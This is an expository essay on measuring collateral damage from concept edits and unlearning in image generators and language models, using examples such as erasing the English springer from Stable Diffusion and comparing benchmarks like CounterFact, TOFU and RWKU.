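# Testing Concept Edits for Spillover with Lexical Taxonomies and Human Similarity Norms

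## Concept edits and relations between words

A concept edit is a change to a trained AI model that aims to remove or alter what the model knows or produces about one concept. Developers use such edits to remove an artist's style, a private person's details or an outdated fact, because retraining a large model from scratch costs far too much. The edits often affect more than intended. In a clear example, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, removed the English springer, a breed of spaniel, from Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that generates pictures from written prompts. They then generated 500 pictures of each of 25 things and counted how often an image classifier's top five labels included the requested thing.

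After the edit to remove the English springer, none of Stable Diffusion's pictures of the breed passed the test. Pictures of Clumber spaniels, Blenheim spaniels, English setters and Border collies also got worse, although the edit was not meant to affect them. Pictures of school buses and most other things unrelated to dogs were about as good as before. The two exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small housing for church bells), which Stable Diffusion had drawn unreliably even before the edit.

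The English springer is the *target concept*, and the unedited Stable Diffusion is the *base model*. *Spillover* is any change outside the target, wanted or not. *Collateral damage* is spillover that makes the model worse at something it should have kept, as happened with the Clumber spaniel. This damage is easy to miss, because a tester who checked buses, churches and trombones but didn't think of spaniels would have passed the edit. Ideally, the result would not depend on what the tester happened to think of.

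### Four ways to edit a model

Researchers usually speak of "knowledge editing" or "unlearning" in language models and "concept erasure" in image generators. These literatures developed separately, but the tasks are closely related. *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) treats unlearning as a constrained form of editing, in which the new answer is a refusal. The targets differ in size, however. A knowledge edit may change one fact about a thing and leave the rest alone. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines erasing a concept from a language model as removing any knowledge about it, so a model with Harry Potter erased should be unable to name his best friends or his author. The two kinds of edit may not spill over in the same way.

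*Locate-and-edit* methods change stored facts in language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced an early and widely used one, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In their running example, a language model correctly places the Space Needle in Seattle, and ROME edits the model to place it in Paris. To find where the fact is stored, they ran a prompt about the Space Needle normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, then repeated the noisy run while restoring one internal state at a time to its value from the first run. The states that brought back "Seattle" included a cluster in the middle layers, at the last word-piece of the subject's name. Most of the effect there came from the feed-forward parts of those layers.

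ROME treats the weight matrix W of one such layer as a lookup table. A key vector k represents the subject, and multiplying it by W gives a value vector that carries what the model recalls about that subject. ROME computes a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", then solves for a new matrix W′ such that W′k = v exactly and the values for other keys change as little as possible. It estimates those other keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. A successor, MEMIT, can make thousands of such changes, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026).

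According to the same survey, *gradient-based unlearning* dominates research on unlearning in language models. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable. Gradient ascent instead makes a *forget set*, a collection of examples that represent the target, less probable. This doesn't protect other text, so a variant called gradient difference trains normally on a *retain set* at the same time to preserve other behaviour. Image generators have their own versions of gradient-based unlearning. In Bui and colleagues' general formulation, training moves the edited model's output for the target's prompt towards the base model's output for a neutral prompt. They used an empty prompt for the English springer.

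*Closed-form edits* need no training loop. Stable Diffusion takes in the prompt through its cross-attention layers, where weight matrices convert the encoded words into signals that steer the picture. A method called TIME, as Bui and colleagues set it out, picks a replacement for the target and looks for the matrix W′ that minimises

‖W′c − Wr‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

Here c encodes the target (say, "English springer") and r the replacement (say, "dog"). The first term makes the target's name affect the picture as the replacement's name did before the edit. The second penalizes changes to the weights, with strength λ. Both terms are squares, so a formula gives the best W′ directly. UCE, which *M-ErasureBench* (2025) lists among the representative methods, works on the same matrices but adds a term for concepts the editor has chosen to keep.

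The last family removes a *direction or feature from internal activations*, the vectors that a network computes on its way from input to output. If a vector u of length one tracks the concept, replacing each activation h with h − (h·u)u removes the part of h along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. Engineers can apply this step each time the model runs or, in many designs, build it into the weights. Some related methods change the activations through training. RMU, which Hong and colleagues class as representation engineering, trains a language model until its activations on the forget set are scrambled. (The "concept vectors" that Hong and colleagues themselves disable are part of the weights, not the activations.) For image generators, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats interventions during generation as a separate class from training and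 closed-form editing.

Much of this work uses an objective of the same form, a sum of two losses, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write out for language models in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* The first loss is small when the target has changed as intended. The second, multiplied by a weight λ, is small when a sample of other knowledge has not changed. No sample covers everything a model knows, so researchers have to choose what to include, both when they edit the model and when they test it.

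### What testers measure

After an edit, testers usually check three things, whose names vary from paper to paper. The first is whether the target changed, which Meng and colleagues call efficacy and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) calls reliability. For the Space Needle, testers prompt the edited model with the original statement and look for "Paris". The second is whether the change survives rewording. A model that outputs "Paris" for one phrasing and "Seattle" for another has learned little more than a new response to a string of words. Meng and colleagues measure this with a paraphrase score, and the 2026 paper calls it generality.

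Whether an edit leaves everything else unchanged is usually called specificity or locality. The test items for this make up the *preservation set*, and they are by far the hardest to choose because "everything else" has no clear boundary. Meng and colleagues' first test used 10,000 records, each with one statement to edit, one paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. An unrelated fact is a fair check for severe damage to the model, but a poor way to detect the loss of a related concept, such as Clumber spaniel.

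For image generators, the second measurement tests whether synonyms still produce the erased concept, such as whether "chapel" still produces a church after "church" has been erased. Bui and colleagues gathered candidate synonyms with ChatGPT, online dictionaries and image search, and kept those whose pictures the classifier usually labelled as the target. Their list for the English springer was "springer spaniel", "springing spaniel", "Welsh springer spaniel" and "English cocker spaniel", but the last two are different breeds. If an edit also erases the Welsh springer, that counts as thorough removal in a synonym test and as collateral damage in a test of neighbouring breeds, even though the pictures could be identical. Researchers have to decide how the two names are related before they can interpret either score, and lexicographers have already done much of that work.

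### Spaniels and cranes

WordNet is a database of English built for computer programs to use. Miller (1995), in *WordNet*, describes its basic unit, the *synset*, as a set of words that share one sense. A synset stands for a meaning, but its words may barely indicate what that meaning is. Georgiev and Georgiev (2025), in *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking*, give the example of the synset containing "horse" and "knight", which means the chess piece.

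The links between synsets matter most here. If an X is a kind of Y, then Y is a *hypernym* of X, and X is a *hyponym* of Y. A small tree shows how this works:

```
animal
└── dog
    └── spaniel
        ├── English springer
        └── Clumber spaniel
```

"Spaniel" is the direct hypernym of "English springer", and "dog" and "animal" are more distant hypernyms. Hyponymy is the reverse relation, so both breeds are hyponyms of "spaniel" and of everything above it. Two concepts that share a direct hypernym, as the two breeds do, are *co-hyponyms*, or siblings.

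The tree is simpler than WordNet's taxonomy. WordNet's data, as reproduced in ConceptNet's *springer spaniel* entry, put a synset for springer spaniels between "spaniel" and "English springer", with the Welsh springer as the only other breed in it. The Clumber is directly under "spaniel", as one of seven hyponyms in ConceptNet's *spaniel* entry, so it is a sibling of the English springer's parent rather than of the English springer itself. The tree also omits levels above "spaniel", since a spaniel is a sporting dog and a sporting dog is a hunting dog. The short tree still works as an illustration, but which concepts count as siblings always depends on how finely the taxonomy's makers divided the categories.

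WordNet is also not quite a tree. Miller notes that a synset usually has only one hypernym, but some have more. "Dog", for example, has two direct hypernyms, "canine" and "domestic animal". Georgiev and Georgiev count 84,505 hypernym links among 82,192 noun meanings in version 3.1, over two thousand more than a strict tree would have.

The relations so far have all held between meanings, but a single word can have several meanings. "Crane" names both a long-necked wading bird and a machine for lifting heavy loads. Open English Wordnet gives each of these its own synset, and has a third for the verb, which means to stretch one's neck, as people do to see over a crowd. Another WordNet listing, *Synonyms/Hypernyms (Ordered by Estimated Frequency) of noun crane*, places the bird under "wading bird" and the machine under "lifting device", and also includes two American writers and a constellation.

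Linguists divide such cases into two kinds. *Polysemy* is one word form with several related senses, like the mouth of an animal and the mouth of a river. *Homonymy* is one form with unrelated senses, like skate the fish and the skate worn on ice. "Crane" is hard to classify. The machine was named for its likeness to the bird, so the word is polysemous by origin, but to a speaker who doesn't know this, it is just one name for two things. WordNet doesn't help classify it, because Miller calls any word with more than one sense polysemous.

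### Where to look for damage

A tester can use a taxonomy to list, before anyone edits the model, the concepts above, below and beside the target, along with the other senses of its name. If collateral damage does fall on the concepts in that list, two laboratories could test for it in the same way and compare their results.

The spaniel case offers some support for the idea but also shows where it might fail. The Border collie was damaged along with the spaniels, yet ConceptNet's *sporting dog* entry lists spaniels and setters as hyponyms but no collies. WordNet groups these dogs partly by the work people bred them for, while an image generator may be more sensitive to a shaggy black-and-white coat. *Similarity norms*, published data on how alike people find two concepts or which features they list for each, might capture that kind of closeness better than a taxonomy does. The two cranes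 are far apart in the taxonomy and nobody would mistake one for the other, but a prompt for either contains the same word. A list of the springer's relatives would also have missed the oboe and the bell cote.

All of this work also concerns images. Clumber and springer spaniels look alike, but a language model may not store what it has learned about them close together. An edit that blurs one breed into the other in images may have a quite different effect on text.

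## Which changes count as damage

After Bui and colleagues removed the English springer from Stable Diffusion, the model's pictures of Clumber spaniels got worse. This counts as collateral damage only because the edit was supposed to leave Clumbers alone. If the target had been "dog", the edit would have needed to worsen those pictures to succeed. So a tester has to say what should happen to each related concept before measuring anything. Researchers have used three reference points for this: the base model, a model retrained without the target's data, and whatever follows logically from the edit. These can lead to different verdicts on the same result.

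### The base model

The simplest approach is to run the same test before and after the edit and count any drop outside the target. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, a test for language models, write the change for a concept c as

Δ(c) = U(base, c) − U(edited, c)

where U measures performance, for instance the share of multiple-choice questions about c that a model answers correctly. This needs only two models, and the editor already has both.

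Comparing an edited model with the original can count even a perfect removal as damage, because some of the model's skill with a neighbouring concept may come from the target's data. For example, a generator trained without pictures of springer spaniels might draw Clumber spaniels a little less well because it had seen fewer long-eared gundogs. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) distinguishes this comparison, which measures how much the model has changed, from comparison with retrained models, which tests whether the change was the right one.

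### A retrained model

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, argue for retraining as the reference. They reserve the term "collateral forgetting" for harm that retraining without the deleted data would have avoided. In effect, they split the drop from the base model into two parts:

U(base) − U(edited) = [U(base) − U(retrained)] + [U(retrained) − U(edited)]

The first bracket is the change from losing the data, which they regard as benign. The second is the change the unlearning method added. In an invented example, a base model draws a recognisable Clumber in 90 out of 100 attempts, a retrained model in 84 and an edited model in 60. The damage is 30 points measured from the base model, but 24 from the retrained model.

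Dolgova and Stich ran their experiments on image classifiers, which label pictures rather than generate them. In one experiment, they deleted half the couch pictures from the training data and retrained. The new classifier still recognised 47.4% of the deleted pictures, because it had learned about couches from the other half. An unlearning method that pushed this figure to zero would therefore have removed too much. A method called Influence Unlearning came within 0.6 points of the retrained classifier on the whole test set, but it recognised only 32.0% of the test couches, compared with 49.6% after retraining. They also prove, for simple models, that this kind of excess harm concentrates near the deleted examples.

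*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) uses "collateral forgetting" more loosely, for any loss of retained performance that accompanies better forgetting. It also gives a condition under which no small change to the weights can avoid that loss. Figures for collateral forgetting from the two papers would not be comparable.

Retraining is slow. Dolgova and Stich needed about 26 minutes to retrain their small classifier, but under four minutes to run their own unlearning method. For a large language model or image generator, retraining after every edit would defeat the purpose of editing. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, treat the retrained language model as the ideal but have to work with substitutes.

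*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example at a smaller scale. It compares a 254-million-parameter language model trained on English Wikipedia with another trained without the articles that a classifier had labelled as biology. The second model was worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment, taken together. It was slightly better on general topics such as culture and history, because more of the same computing budget went into them. A comparison with the first model would count the worse predictions as damage, even though neither model had been edited.

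How much the neighbours lose also depends on what the trainers delete. When Shilov and colleagues also removed the medicine, chemistry and environment articles, the model learned less biology but lost more of the related knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and treated biology as the neighbour to protect. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual words and word-pieces reduced biology knowledge less than removing whole documents did. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse at biology questions.

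There is no single "model retrained without medicine" to compare with. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes the same objection using Spider-Man as an example. Deleting only the copyrighted images leaves photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, but deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue removes far more than the developers intended. Even then, a retrained model might produce something close to Spider-Man by generalising from the remaining data. Results also vary by chance between retraining runs. The retrained classifier's accuracy on test couches had a standard deviation of 5.2 points over five runs, so one retrained model isn't enough to establish a small difference.

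I think these objections weigh more heavily on the target than on its neighbours.

An edit meant to remove Spider-Man has failed if the model still draws him, regardless of what a model retrained without him would draw. When retraining is feasible, the retrained model is still the fairest standard for judging whether the edit has damaged a neighbouring concept, such as the Clumber spaniel.

### Logical consequence

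The remaining reference point is what follows logically from the edit, which can be worked out without a second model. If an edit makes something true, the model should also change its answers about whatever follows from it, and it is wrong if those answers stay the same. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests this in language models by moving things between categories. If an edit turns a cobra into a kind of dog, the cobra should now bark and play fetch, but it should keep any properties that snakes and dogs share.

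Nineteen people who answered the same kind of questions gave the expected answer about 87% of the time, so these expectations are not just the researchers' own. After edits with ROME, the language model answered correctly for 43% of the properties that should have changed and 76% of those that should have stayed the same. A tester who compared the edited model only with the base model would have counted many of the missing changes as preserved knowledge.

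Removing a fact raises the same issue in reverse, since other facts may imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented family in which Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If this fact is removed from a model but the model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, the removed fact can still be deduced, so at least one of the other two must also be removed. Either will do, so there is often no unique set of facts to remove. For more than half the facts in their data, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove.

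They therefore score each edit against the minimal set that it comes closest to removing. *Recall* is the share of that set that the edit removes, and low recall is called *under-erasure*. *Accuracy* is the share of all other facts that it preserves, and low accuracy is called *collateral damage*. Across four unlearning methods and four language models, edits either fell short on recall or lost more than 20% of the irrelevant facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) addresses under-erasure by searching for the chains of facts that lead back to the target and cutting them.

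Logic gives less guidance when an edit only makes something false. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street, a question with many possible answers and little reason to prefer one. Hase and colleagues were able to calculate the right probabilities for a small artificial world, but nobody can do that for a world without dogs.

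### Expected effects by relation

A taxonomy lets testers write down most of their expectations in advance. The table below lists them for removing "dog", with "cat" placed beside "dog" under "animal" in the short tree.

| Relation to "dog" | Example | What should happen | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyponym | English springer, Chihuahua | Goes | Under-erasure if it remains |
| Hypernym | animal | Stays, but loses its dogs | Collateral damage if other animals suffer; under-erasure if dogs still appear |
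| Sibling | cat | Stays | Collateral damage if it gets worse |
| Other sense | "to dog" someone's footsteps | Stays | Collateral damage if it gets worse |

The two kinds of failure need separate scores, because a method can avoid one by committing the other. *CRCE* (Xue, Moroshko and colleagues, 2025), which calls collateral damage "over-erasure", compared several ways of removing everyday objects from Stable Diffusion. The paper's reimplementation of RealEra left neighbouring concepts recognisable in 77% of pictures, close to the base model's 81%, but the target was still recognisable in 49%. Receler cut the target to 2%, but it also cut the neighbours to 9%.

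If the target is only the English springer, most of the entries change:

| Relation to "English springer" | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower description | a muddy English springer | Goes |
| Hypernym | spaniel, dog, animal | Stays, with one breed fewer |
| Sibling | Clumber spaniel | Stays |
| Other sense of part of the name | Springer the publisher | Stays |

With another spaniel breed as the target, the Clumber is now a concept to keep, and "dog" is a hypernym to protect. Under-erasure can now occur in only a few places, mostly synonyms and longer descriptions, while every other breed could suffer collateral damage. Removing the target's examples also affects closely related concepts more. One breed is a noticeable part of "spaniel" but a negligible part of "animal", so a small decline in pictures of spaniels in general might be no more than retraining without those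 examples would cause.

### The disputed cells

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) holds that erasing "dog" should also erase every breed. Its benchmark for image generators, SEE, arranges 79 everyday objects under 11 broader categories, with variants by size, colour and material beneath each object. The *erase set* is the target and everything below it in the tree, and the *preserve set* is everything else. Removing "vehicle" should therefore also remove cars and red cars, but removing "car" should not affect buses. The rule is logical, since every Chihuahua is a dog. It is also practical, because an edit is of little use as a safeguard if users can get around it with a more specific word.

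The rule is harder to apply to knowledge. Hong and colleagues' definition of erasure covers any knowledge about a concept, but the fact that Laika orbited the Earth is as much about the history of spaceflight as about dogs. Retraining may also lead to the opposite conclusion. If developers delete only the pictures with "dog" in the caption, those captioned "Chihuahua" remain, and a retrained generator could probably still draw a Chihuahua.

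Xue and colleagues ask a language model which concepts should be removed along with the target, which should stay, and how certain each case is, then convert the answers into weights from 0.2 to 1. When the target is "dog", Chihuahuas and puppies should be removed but cats and coyotes should stay. Weights like these would let doubtful cases count for less in a test, although here they depend on a language model's judgement.

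The hypernym row also leaves open what a language model should answer when asked to name a common pet. Xu and colleagues use two substitutes for the missing retrained model. They reward refusals, and they flatten the model's probabilities so that no answer stands out, because their base model was similarly unsure about invented facts. Both make sense for a question with one answer, such as the title of Stephen King's first published novel, but not for the pet question, which still has plenty of correct answers. The edit doesn't determine whether "cat" or "goldfish" should replace "dog", so a fair test can accept either. It would count "dog" as under-erasure, and a refusal or "spoon" as collateral damage.

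### A fixed rule or a curve

Rinberg and colleagues avoid deciding such cases. They rank Wikipedia topics by closeness to the target and plot the drop in accuracy against distance. They expect large drops near the target and small ones far away, but do not prescribe the curve's shape in between. They suspect that a completely flat curve would be undesirable.

This allows for the gradual decline that retraining might cause, whereas SEE's rule applies the same standard to "bus" and "fork" after "car" is removed. But a curve alone cannot separate wanted drops from unwanted ones, because a concept's closeness to the target doesn't determine whether it should be removed too. Xue and colleagues measured distances in CLIP, the model that encodes prompts for Stable Diffusion, and found "dog" closer to "cat" (0.419) than to "guide dog" (0.539). If an edit to remove "dog" followed those distances,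 it would damage "cat" before it removed "guide dog".

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) divides test items for language models into those to forget, closely related ones to keep and generic ones to keep. A taxonomy can supply a similar division. Testers could first sort concepts by their relation to the edited concept, then plot damage against distance only for those that should be kept.

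## How current studies choose what to preserve

Few studies sort related concepts in this way. Most reuse someone else's preservation set, often one built before 2025, and report a single score for it. The makers of these sets chose their items in quite different ways, and their choices largely determine which kinds of damage a test can detect.

### Facts to keep after a knowledge edit

The simplest method is to pick items at random. Meng and colleagues took the unrelated facts in their first test from zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), a collection of factual questions that researchers adapted for testing edits to language models. In the sample record they print, the edit concerns the year the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, entered service. The preservation question is when the Wave Hill walk-off, a strike on an Australian cattle station, ended. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which introduced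 the MEND editing method, similarly pairs an edit about the British prime minister with a question about Lionel Messi's team.

Meng and colleagues tried seven editing methods on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model answered 24.2% of the zsRE preservation questions correctly before any edit, and between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing, depending on the method. They then built a second test, CounterFact, with items closer to the edited fact, which exposed a problem that barely showed on zsRE. The model scored 78.1% on this test before editing, 40.4% after plain fine-tuning on the new fact, and 37.9% after MEND. The two tests use different edits and score answers differently, so the drops aren't directly comparable.

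The zsRE score also depends on how a model words its answers. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 of the preservation questions to an unedited Llama 3 model and found that only about 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset's. Of those that agreed, just 0.5% used the expected wording. This may explain an odd result in *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), where one of the methods compared, UnKE, raised the zsRE preservation score from 41.6 to 49.9 but cut the CounterFact score from 86.8 to 47.5. Training on zsRE questions probably moved the model's answers towards the expected style, since edits to some facts are unlikely to have taught it more about unrelated ones.

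### One CounterFact item

CounterFact has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert and, in most cases, ten preservation prompts about other subjects. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. To find its neighbours, Meng and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other things with headquarters in Ankara, and then sampled ten prompts about them. The ten cover these subjects:

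- TRT Haber and TRT Avaz, two television channels
- AnadoluJet, an airline
- the National Intelligence Organization
- the Turkish Red Crescent
- the Turkish Historical Society
- MKE Ankaragücü and Gençlerbirliği, two football clubs
- the Agricultural Bank, which appears twice with different wording

The edited model passes a prompt if it gives "Ankara" a higher probability than "Glasgow". If it passes eight of the ten prompts, its score for this record is 80%.

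The ten neighbours share the target's answer, but none is another university. Meng and colleagues chose them because they expected subjects with the same answer to lie close together inside the model, which would make them more vulnerable to the edit. A tester working from a taxonomy would instead start with Gazi University's siblings, such as Hacettepe University, which is also in Ankara. The preservation prompts don't cover universities in general or other facts about Gazi University, such as when it opened.

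Sometimes this procedure picks siblings anyway. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson et al., 2023) discusses an edit that changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, to English. One of its neighbours is the philosopher Montesquieu. Every neighbour for this edit is a person because only people have mother tongues, whereas almost any kind of organisation can have its headquarters in Ankara. How much we can learn about siblings from a CounterFact score therefore depends on the relation being edited.

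Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also object to the scoring, because a model that now puts the Turkish Red Crescent in Istanbul still passes as long as it rates Ankara as more likely than Glasgow. They made the test harder by keeping the same neighbours but placing the edited statement before each prompt. For example, the model is given the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English just before it completes a sentence about Montesquieu's. This lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 83% to 63% without an edit and from 79% to 33% after a ROME edit. The extra sentence itself explains some of the drop, but the edited model's score fell by more than twice as much as the unedited model's. A test can therefore include the right neighbours and still miss damage because of how it prompts the model.

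Studies still usually use CounterFact and zsRE. Cai and colleagues used both in October 2026. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) also used both to re-test AlphaEdit, a popular editing method. It found that 2,000 edits cut Llama 3's CounterFact preservation score from about 89% to under 70%. Limited resources sometimes restrict the sample size. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) tested 120 edits from a subset of 1,031 records.

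### Other facts about the same subject

RippleEdits, a test of 4,000 edits to language models, uses questions about the edited subject itself. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for 54 relations that list which other relations depend on each one. For instance, if an edit changes someone's mother, their siblings and aunts may change too, but their date of birth should not. Four of the six criteria in RippleEdits test whether the edit has the consequences it should. The other two, Preservation and Relation Specificity, test whether facts that should stay the same do so.

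In their example, an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. *Preservation* checks that Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister, and *Relation Specificity* checks that his mother hasn't changed. Preservation applies only when a relation can have several answers, so there is roughly one Preservation question for every two edits, compared with four to eight for Relation Specificity. A model passes Preservation if it names any one of the original answers. The test is easy enough that *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a perfect Preservation score in every condition, over 100 edits.

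Relation Specificity is much harder. Cohen and colleagues count only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, but GPT-2 answered just 34% to 39% of them correctly afterwards, depending on the editing method. *The Anatomy of an Edit* reports Relation Specificity but not Preservation. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports both, along with zsRE.

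None of these questions concerns another musician, musicians in general, or the other sense of "prince", a king's son. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that RippleEdits also doesn't test facts distant from the edit. For example, an edit to France's capital shouldn't affect the population of Poland, but the benchmark doesn't test this. They explain that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

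### What a language model should keep after unlearning

For *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They trained language models on all 200, then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of them. The three preservation sets are increasingly distant from the target: the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general world facts. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives their sizes as 400, 100 and 117 questions.

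TOFU comes close to a deliberate test of siblings, because it requires a model to forget one author and keep others. It also makes a retrained model practical, since the trainers only need to repeat the last stage of training without the material to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues use the retrained model to judge whether the target has been forgotten, but it could serve equally well as the reference for measuring damage to the other authors.

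Scores for the retained authors can overstate how well a method preserves knowledge, however, because many unlearning methods train on those authors to protect them. *CURaTE* (2026) lists 3,800 training items for protecting retained authors, which equals the number of questions about the 190 authors left after removing ten. A high score may show only that the training worked on the questions it included. Scores for the real authors are better evidence of how an edit affects neighbours that training did not protect. TOFU has no set for broader concepts, such as what a novelist does.

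Rinberg and colleagues name TOFU as one of the two most widely used unlearning benchmarks, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the "de facto testbed" for language models. Shared software helps keep it in use. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit, collects common benchmarks, methods and metrics and releases trained models. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) starts from one of these models, already trained on TOFU's invented authors. Starting from the same model makes results easier to compare, but it also means that later studies inherit TOFU's choice of neighbours.

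The other benchmark in Rinberg and colleagues' pair is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It targets hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, which is much larger than a single concept. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers use MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to check what survives.

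MMLU's subjects happen to include some close neighbours, such as virology and computer security. But researchers usually report a single average over the whole exam. If every subject counted equally, a fall of 40 points in virology alone would lower the average by only 0.7 points. Rinberg and colleagues also object that the questions to forget and those to keep come from entirely different sources, and that researchers rarely say how much the two overlap.

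Some researchers have responded by adding tests closer to the edited material. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found that no edit lowered accuracy on an MMLU-based test by more than 1.17% and built its own preservation questions instead. *RA²* (2026) reports scores for knowledge adjacent to the forgotten material alongside the plain MMLU score. Its unlearning method protects this adjacent knowledge with reference points called anchors. Cutting the anchors from 5,000 to 512 lowered one adjacent-knowledge score from 41.77 to 36.95 but left the MMLU score nearly unchanged.

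### Neighbours from Wikipedia links

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose neighbours deliberately for *RWKU* (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning). They picked 200 of the most famous people, including Stephen King, as targets for language models to forget. For each person, they followed the hyperlinks on the person's Wikipedia page, then used popularity and GPT-4's judgement to select things closely related to the person but not entirely part of the target. This produced 11,379 neighbour questions, about 57 per person. They built these the same way as the target questions, which they had filtered to keep only those Llama 3 could already answer. This avoids much of the mismatch that Liu and colleagues found in zsRE.

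The links represent many kinds of relation. Stephen King's page could lead to another horror writer, to the film of *The Shining*, or to the state of Maine. Only the other writer is King's sibling in a taxonomy, and a single neighbour score can't show which kind of relation was damaged. Testing neighbours is still a large improvement on the checks used in the earliest well-known attempt to make a language model forget Harry Potter. According to Jin and colleagues, that study used general common-sense tests such as HellaSwag to check what the model retained, and included no questions about other fictional wizards.

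Studies in 2026 still use RWKU, but not always in the same way. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes the first ten people one at a time and uses the original kind of neighbour question, along with MMLU and two other general tests. *RepSelect* (2026) removes ten people together. Its 275 neighbour questions are about the next ten people on the list, who may have no connection to the first ten except fame, and its training includes passages about these next ten. The two papers' neighbour scores therefore measure different things, although they have the same name.

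Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, treat RWKU as a standard benchmark and add their own, built from databases that store facts as links between things. If the target fact is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, they might test whether the model still knows where he was born. They exclude any fact whose answer lies within three links of the forgotten answer, so that the model can't use it to infer that answer. This makes the forgotten and preserved facts easier to tell apart, but it also removes the closest facts, where damage seems most likely, from the preservation test. Their unlearning method does use close neighbours, as examples of what the model should retain during training.

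These benchmarks mostly cover named people or broad subject areas. Hong and colleagues remove whole concepts from language models, then test whether other knowledge is preserved by asking the models about unrelated concepts.

### Objects, characters and captions

The usual test of object erasure in image generators comes from ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), an early erasure method that Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023. The tester erases one of ten kinds of object, then counts how often a classifier recognises the erased object and the other nine in pictures the edited model generates. Saha and colleagues list UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM among the later methods whose papers follow this protocol, sometimes with other datasets.

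The ten are the categories of Imagenette, a small photo collection designed to be easy to classify: tench, English springer, cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. Classifiers seldom confuse these categories, which makes them suitable for a quick check but also means that hardly any are closely related. When the English springer is the target, the only other animal is the tench, a freshwater fish. Bui and colleagues still used the English springer as a target in 2025, and found damage to other spaniels only because they added more breeds to the test.

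When the target is a cartoon character or an artist's style, researchers usually pick a few others by hand to check that the edit preserves them. A study that removes Snoopy might check Mickey Mouse and Pikachu. All three are cartoon characters, so the test does cover siblings of the target. But a different researcher might choose Charlie Brown, who comes from the same comic strip and was drawn by the same artist, and get a much worse result. Without a rule for choosing, readers can't tell whether a good score reflects a precise edit or test concepts that are only distantly related to the target.

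The broadest check uses captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs captioned by people. Testers generate pictures from a large sample of these captions and usually report two numbers. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the overall statistics of the generated pictures with those of real photographs, and the CLIP score measures how well each picture matches its caption. Both summarise the whole sample, so the loss of one breed of dog would barely change either number. Broader benchmarks, such as SEE and the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, are now also available.

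### What the common sets cover

Researchers have good reasons to keep using these sets. MMLU and the COCO captions already exist, and CounterFact's neighbours come from a database query, so nobody has to judge what is related. When the items and the base model stay the same, readers can compare a method from 2026 directly with one from 2022. General exams and everyday captions also resemble what people ask of these models, so they give a fair idea of how much spillover an ordinary user would notice.

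A broad sample can also catch damage that nobody would think to look for, including errors that a list of the edited concept's relatives in a taxonomy would miss. After Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the prompt also mentioned the museum.

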